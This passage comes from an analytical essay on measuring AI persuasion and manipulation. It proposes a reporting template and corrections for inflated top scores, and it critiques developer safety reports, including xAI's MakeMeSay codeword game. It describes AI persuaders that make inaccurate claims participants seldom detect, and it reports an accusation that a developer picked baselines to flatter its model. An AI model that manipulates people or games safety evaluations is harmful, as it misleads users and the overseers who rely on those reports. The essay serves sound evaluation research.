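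The experiments provide some support for a limit on how far people can be persuaded. Re-ranking helped the weaker open models much more than the stronger closed ones, as it would if the closed models were already close to that limit. The newest models in the study of expert persuaders were not clearly more persuasive than the best model of early 2025. Reading speed also sets a limit. In that study, the AI wrote about 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. It made about three times as many checkable claims as the version that wrote at human speed and length, and was 4.2 points more persuasive. If each doubling of the claims added the same amount, the next doubling would add about 2.6 points. But a participant would then have to read some 250 words a minute, about as fast as most adults read, with no time left to reply.

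Other results count against a nearby limit. The facts-and-evidence prompt helped the two most persuasive models in *Levers* more than it helped the older GPT-4o, the opposite of what a common ceiling would produce. The AI also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, though they might have seemed close to the limit of persuasion in a text chat. Among participants who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

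Limited attention is a severe constraint on a campaign that has to interrupt strangers, but a much weaker one on a company whose chatbot people already consult or a system whose reports an official has to read. Such a company or system could also spread its claims over many conversations instead of fitting them into 14 minutes. The sceptical case is therefore strong against predictions that a campaign could quickly and permanently change a whole electorate's views, but it is much less reassuring about a few people who deal with the same system every day.

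## What a report should state, and what published reports state

To judge whether a search matched a particular actor, a reader needs to know what the evaluator tried, how many people they tried it on, and what they left out. Nine entries would cover this, and most evaluators could fit them on one page.

### A reporting template

The last column of the table is the template filled in for the equal split of the invented test. The search uses 50 people for each of the 16 prompts, and the winning prompt is then tested on 800 new people. Each stage also has 800 controls. The effects shown are the averages that the earlier formulas give for such a test.

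| What to state | Error it prevents | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions tried, including abandoned ones | Readers underestimate how much luck the top score contains | 16 prompts, none abandoned |
| Selection rule, and when the evaluator fixed it | The evaluator picks a flattering rule after seeing the scores | Highest average opinion right after the chat; fixed before recruitment |
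| Sizes of the search and held-out samples | Readers mistake a noisy score for a precise one | Search: 50 people per prompt and 800 controls. Held-out: 800 people and 800 new controls |
| Best measured effect, and its held-out or corrected value with an interval | Readers take the inflated score for the true effect | 14.7 points in the search; 10.2 (8.2 to 12.2) on held-out people |
| Effect of the average condition | Readers mistake the result of a search for the model's usual effect | 9.0 points (7.0 to 11.0) |
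| Elicitation budget | Readers mistake a weak search for a weak model | Two people writing prompts for two weeks; 3,200 participants; no further training or re-ranking |
| Actor assumed | Readers apply the figure to somebody with very different resources | A political campaign that can run 100,000 test conversations |
| Resources left untested, with estimated gains | Readers treat a missing test as a gain of zero | Larger search: 2.3 points. Re-ranking: 2.3 points. Reinforcement learning and repeated contact: unknown |
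| Model version and date | Readers apply the figure to a later release | One named release, tested in September 2026 |

Both estimated gains come from earlier results. A campaign with about 100,000 test participants would on average find a prompt worth 12.5 points, 2.3 points more than this evaluator's winner. Re-ranking added an average of 2.3 points for the open models in the *Levers* experiments.

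A condition counts as tried once the evaluator has seen how participants responded to it, even in a small pilot. If the evaluator tested 64 prompts on 50 people each but mentioned only 16, readers using the overstatement formula would expect the top score to be 4.4 points too high, when the correct figure is 5.9. Prompts that the evaluator rejected before any participant saw them, perhaps because an AI judge scored them badly, don't add to this overstatement. They belong under the elicitation budget because they show how widely the evaluator searched.

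The evaluator should also publish every condition's score and standard error in an appendix. Readers can then apply whichever correction they trust and see whether the winner was far ahead or practically tied. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that leaderboards of AI models show corrected scores beside the raw ranking, along with the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. On SWE-bench Verified, that range was first to sixth for both of the tied leaders.

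### What developers have published

Several developers now treat persuasion as a possible source of severe harm, often calling it harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists it as a misuse risk alongside weapons and cyber attacks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven areas of critical risk. Among developers that test for it, some publish reports that would let a reader fill in much more of the template than others do.

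Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has the most detailed description of a method. The company recruited 610 people through the paid-study platform Prolific. In the adversarial condition, 421 people chatted with a model that was instructed to win them over to a given position and had a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards. The outcomes resembled those in the later policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues.

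Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most of these measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near its alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. The effect sizes appear only in a chart, and the company doesn't give the threshold's value. The sample size per model is also unclear, because the chart's caption applies 421 and 189 to each model, but those two numbers already add up to the study's total of 610.

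The company describes one adversarial set-up and mentions "multiple versions" of Gemini 3 Pro without saying how many. The chart shows the final version. If the company chose that version because it was the one going on sale, luck in the persuasion test didn't affect the choice, so the number of earlier versions doesn't matter. The company doesn't mention repeating the test on new people. Akbulut and colleagues describe their later study of Gemini 3 Pro as an expansion of these methods and results, but it would count as a repeat measurement only to the extent that its participants were new.

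Google DeepMind was more exact about repeated attempts elsewhere in the same report. To test whether the model could do machine-learning research, the company ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew 16 of those runs at random and took the best score in each draw. On one task it used the average instead, because the model couldn't see its own scores and so couldn't tell which attempt to keep. An evaluator of persuasion should likewise credit a campaign with the best of many prompts only if the campaign could tell which prompt was best.

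Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a "maximum odds ratio" of 3.6 for belief change, compared with a baseline without AI. The result comes from tests of the model's Deep Think mode and is the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. A maximum is a selected result, but the card doesn't state how many odds ratios the company compared, how many people took part, how wide the uncertainty interval was or whether anyone repeated the measurement. Without these details, a reader can't tell how much luck raised the 3.6, if at all.

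Readers also can't tell what the 3.6 refers to. The highest odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro in the 24 comparisons by Akbulut and colleagues was 4.76, so the 3.6 must come from a different set of comparisons or participants. Equal maximums are weak evidence that two models are equally persuasive, since one could do better on every other measure.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, with parts on threat models, elicitation and independent external testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi complains that some scores were impossible to interpret, and accuses Google of switching between two older models as the baseline so that Argon always looks better. The clearest example in the post concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, rather than manipulation. But choosing a baseline after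 seeing the scores is also a form of selection, so the template's entry on the selection rule should cover it.

xAI used a test without human participants. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company ran MakeMeSay, a game from OpenAI that xAI traces to the 2024 system card for OpenAI's o1 model. It works as follows:

1. One model, the attacker, receives a secret codeword.
2. It talks to a second model, the defender, and tries to get the defender to say the codeword without saying it first.
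3. The attacker loses if the defender guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI doesn't state the number of games. Luck could easily explain a difference of five percentage points over 100 games per model, but probably not over 1,000. xAI also doesn't state how many attacker prompts it tried or whether it repeated the test.

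xAI concluded from the low score that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, since the game is a particularly simple test of manipulation. The score is weak support for that conclusion. In the study of expert persuaders, Grok 4.20 was one of the models that together moved people's opinions by an average of about 13 points. Getting another model to say a word by accident is evidently a different skill from changing a person's mind with facts, so a win rate in this game can't stand in for a persuasive effect.

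Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had no persuasion threshold to compare results against. A developer without a threshold could still fill in the template, but readers would have to decide for themselves what level of persuasiveness is dangerous.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Better than cards on most measures | Maximum odds ratio of 3.6 | Win rate of 8% |
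| Out of how many | One adversarial set-up; number of model versions not stated | Not stated | One game; number of prompts not stated |
| Sample | 610 people | Not stated | No people; number of games not stated |
| Measured again | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Version tested | Final version | Deep Think mode | Single-agent mode, before safeguards |

### Whether an inflated figure is a safe error

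A risk assessor might accept that top scores are too high and still want to use them, because underestimating a dangerous model could harm a great many people, while overestimating a harmless one takes up some of its developer's time and money. On this view, the inflation is a built-in safety margin, and removing it makes the assessment less cautious.

One error may well be that much worse than the other. But inflation is a poor safety margin because its size depends on how the evaluator divided the participants, not on how much danger the evaluator might have missed. In the invented searches with 1,600 people, it ranged from 0.6 to 8.8 points. It varies in real results too. Xu and colleagues estimated inflation of more than one percentage point on only half of their 14 benchmarks.

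Raw scores can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose that the prompts for model A have an average effect of 11 points and those for model B an average of 9, with the same spread as before. One laboratory tests 4 prompts for A on 400 people each, and another tests 64 prompts for B on 25 people each. On average, the first laboratory reports 12.9 points for a winning prompt whose true effect is 12.3, and the second reports 19.0 for one whose true effect is 10.2. A regulator who relied on the reported figures would put stricter limits on B, the less persuasive model, because its laboratory had tested each prompt on so few people.

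Developers would soon learn to get a low figure by testing only a few prompts on large groups, which reduces the inflation but also makes the search less likely to find a strong prompt. A developer who searched widely would report a higher figure and might face restrictions. If everyone reported held-out effects instead, a wide search would raise the figure only by as much as it had actually improved the prompt.

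Inflation can hide a growing danger, because safety reports often compare a new model with an older one, as Google DeepMind does. Suppose an evaluator reported a raw top score of 13.4 points for last year's model, whose winning prompt had a true effect of 10.6. This year the evaluator tests the new model's winning prompt on held-out people and again gets 13.4. The two models look equally persuasive, although the new one is 2.8 points more persuasive.

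The inflation is also unrelated to the methods the evaluator never tried. It shrinks as the groups get larger, so an evaluator who relies on it to make up for a weak search has less protection after collecting better data.

### Adding an explicit margin

A cautious evaluator can start from the unbiased estimate and add a margin for each reason to expect a higher effect. In the filled-in template, the winner's held-out effect is 10.2 points, and the upper end of its interval is 12.2. Adding 2.3 points to the upper end for a larger search and another 2.3 for re-ranking gives 16.8. This sum is deliberately cautious because it uses the top of the interval and assumes that the two gains don't overlap.

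The result is higher than the raw score of 14.7, so correcting for the winner's curse doesn't have to make an assessment less cautious. Readers can also see where the caution comes from. If a later experiment shows that re-ranking has no effect for this model, the evaluator can subtract 2.3 points. A reviewer who thinks weeks of repeated contact could add another 5 points can add them and explain why. Nobody could revise the raw score this way, because its 4.4 points of luck don't correspond to any of these possibilities.

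The template still has two unknowns, the effects of reinforcement learning and repeated contact. Filling them in with a large number would give a false impression of knowledge, but a decision-maker can ask how large they would have to be to matter. If a company had set its limit at 20 points, the two effects together would have to add 3.2 points to the cautious estimate before the model crossed it. Two releases of GPT-4o differ by more than that, so the company would have good reason to test at least one of the effects before relying on the result.

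Google DeepMind already uses margins of this general kind. It allows for the limits of its evaluations when it decides whether a model has reached a critical level, and it applies the corresponding safeguards if it can't rule that out. It also sets its alert thresholds below the critical levels. This gap, which it calls a "safety buffer", lets it assume that a model below the alert threshold won't be followed by one above the critical level before the next regular test. The company doesn't state the size of either margin for manipulation, so outsiders can't check whether the margins are large enough to make up for a search that was too weak.

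When an evaluator has only the search data and must decide immediately, the upper limits described earlier are a better basis for caution than the top score, because they have a known chance of being too low for the conditions tested. The evaluator would still have to add a margin for everything outside those conditions.

### The cost of testing again before a release

Developers are often in a hurry to release a model, and a second experiment takes time and money. The money is a minor obstacle for a large company. Assuming a plausible $5 per participant in pay and fees for a short chat, the 800 people and 800 controls in the second stage would cost $8,000.

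Making the search precise enough to need no second stage would cost far more. Xu and colleagues derive a rule for how large a benchmark must be to keep the inflation of the top score below a chosen level when the leaders are tied. For 16 equally persuasive prompts, with individual opinions varying by 20 points as before, the rule requires about 1,250 people per prompt to keep the inflation below one point. That is 20,000 people, or $100,000 at the same price, not counting any controls.

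Recruitment doesn't have to take long either. In the tournament of human persuaders, researchers collected 9,475 conversations in three weeks. At that rate, 800 conversations and 800 control conversations would take about four days. An AI persuader might be faster, because participants don't have to wait for a human partner. Preparing the study, getting ethical approval and analysing the data would probably take longer than the conversations, but the evaluator can do most of the preparation while the search is running.

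The harder problem is that the final version of a model may be ready only shortly before its release. Developers already deal with this in other tests. For Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers worked with a similar earlier version. A persuasion evaluator could run the whole search on an early version, then test only the winning prompt on the final one. The held-out result would be an unbiased estimate for the model people will use. The prompt might not be the best one for the final version, which is another reason to include a margin.

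A second test is unnecessary if no plausible result could change the decision. In the invented test, the ordinary upper limit for the tested prompts is about 20.4 points before the held-out stage, and the margins for a larger search and re-ranking raise it to 25. A company whose threshold is 30 points could stop there. If its threshold were 20, it would have to treat the model as too persuasive or gather more evidence, and the second test would on average lower the cautious estimate to 16.8. The company would then have a strong reason to pay for the test, because $8,000 is much less than the cost of restricting a product unnecessarily.

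Evaluators who lack the resources for even this can set aside part of the original sample before the search starts, or apply shrinkage to the scores they have. They can also test a single prompt that did well in earlier published research. Its score in their own data needs no correction, though it may be far below the highest achievable score.

Opinion a month after the chat is harder to measure before release, because spending more does not shorten the wait. A developer could publish the immediate effect at release and add the later one when it is available. Google DeepMind already reserves the right to update its model cards, for example with improved evaluations. It has also released the materials for its manipulation studies, as King announced, so a university or government institute could recruit its own participants and repeat the test after the model is on sale. To test the same result,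 they would need the developer to identify the exact model version, prompt and measure behind the published figure.
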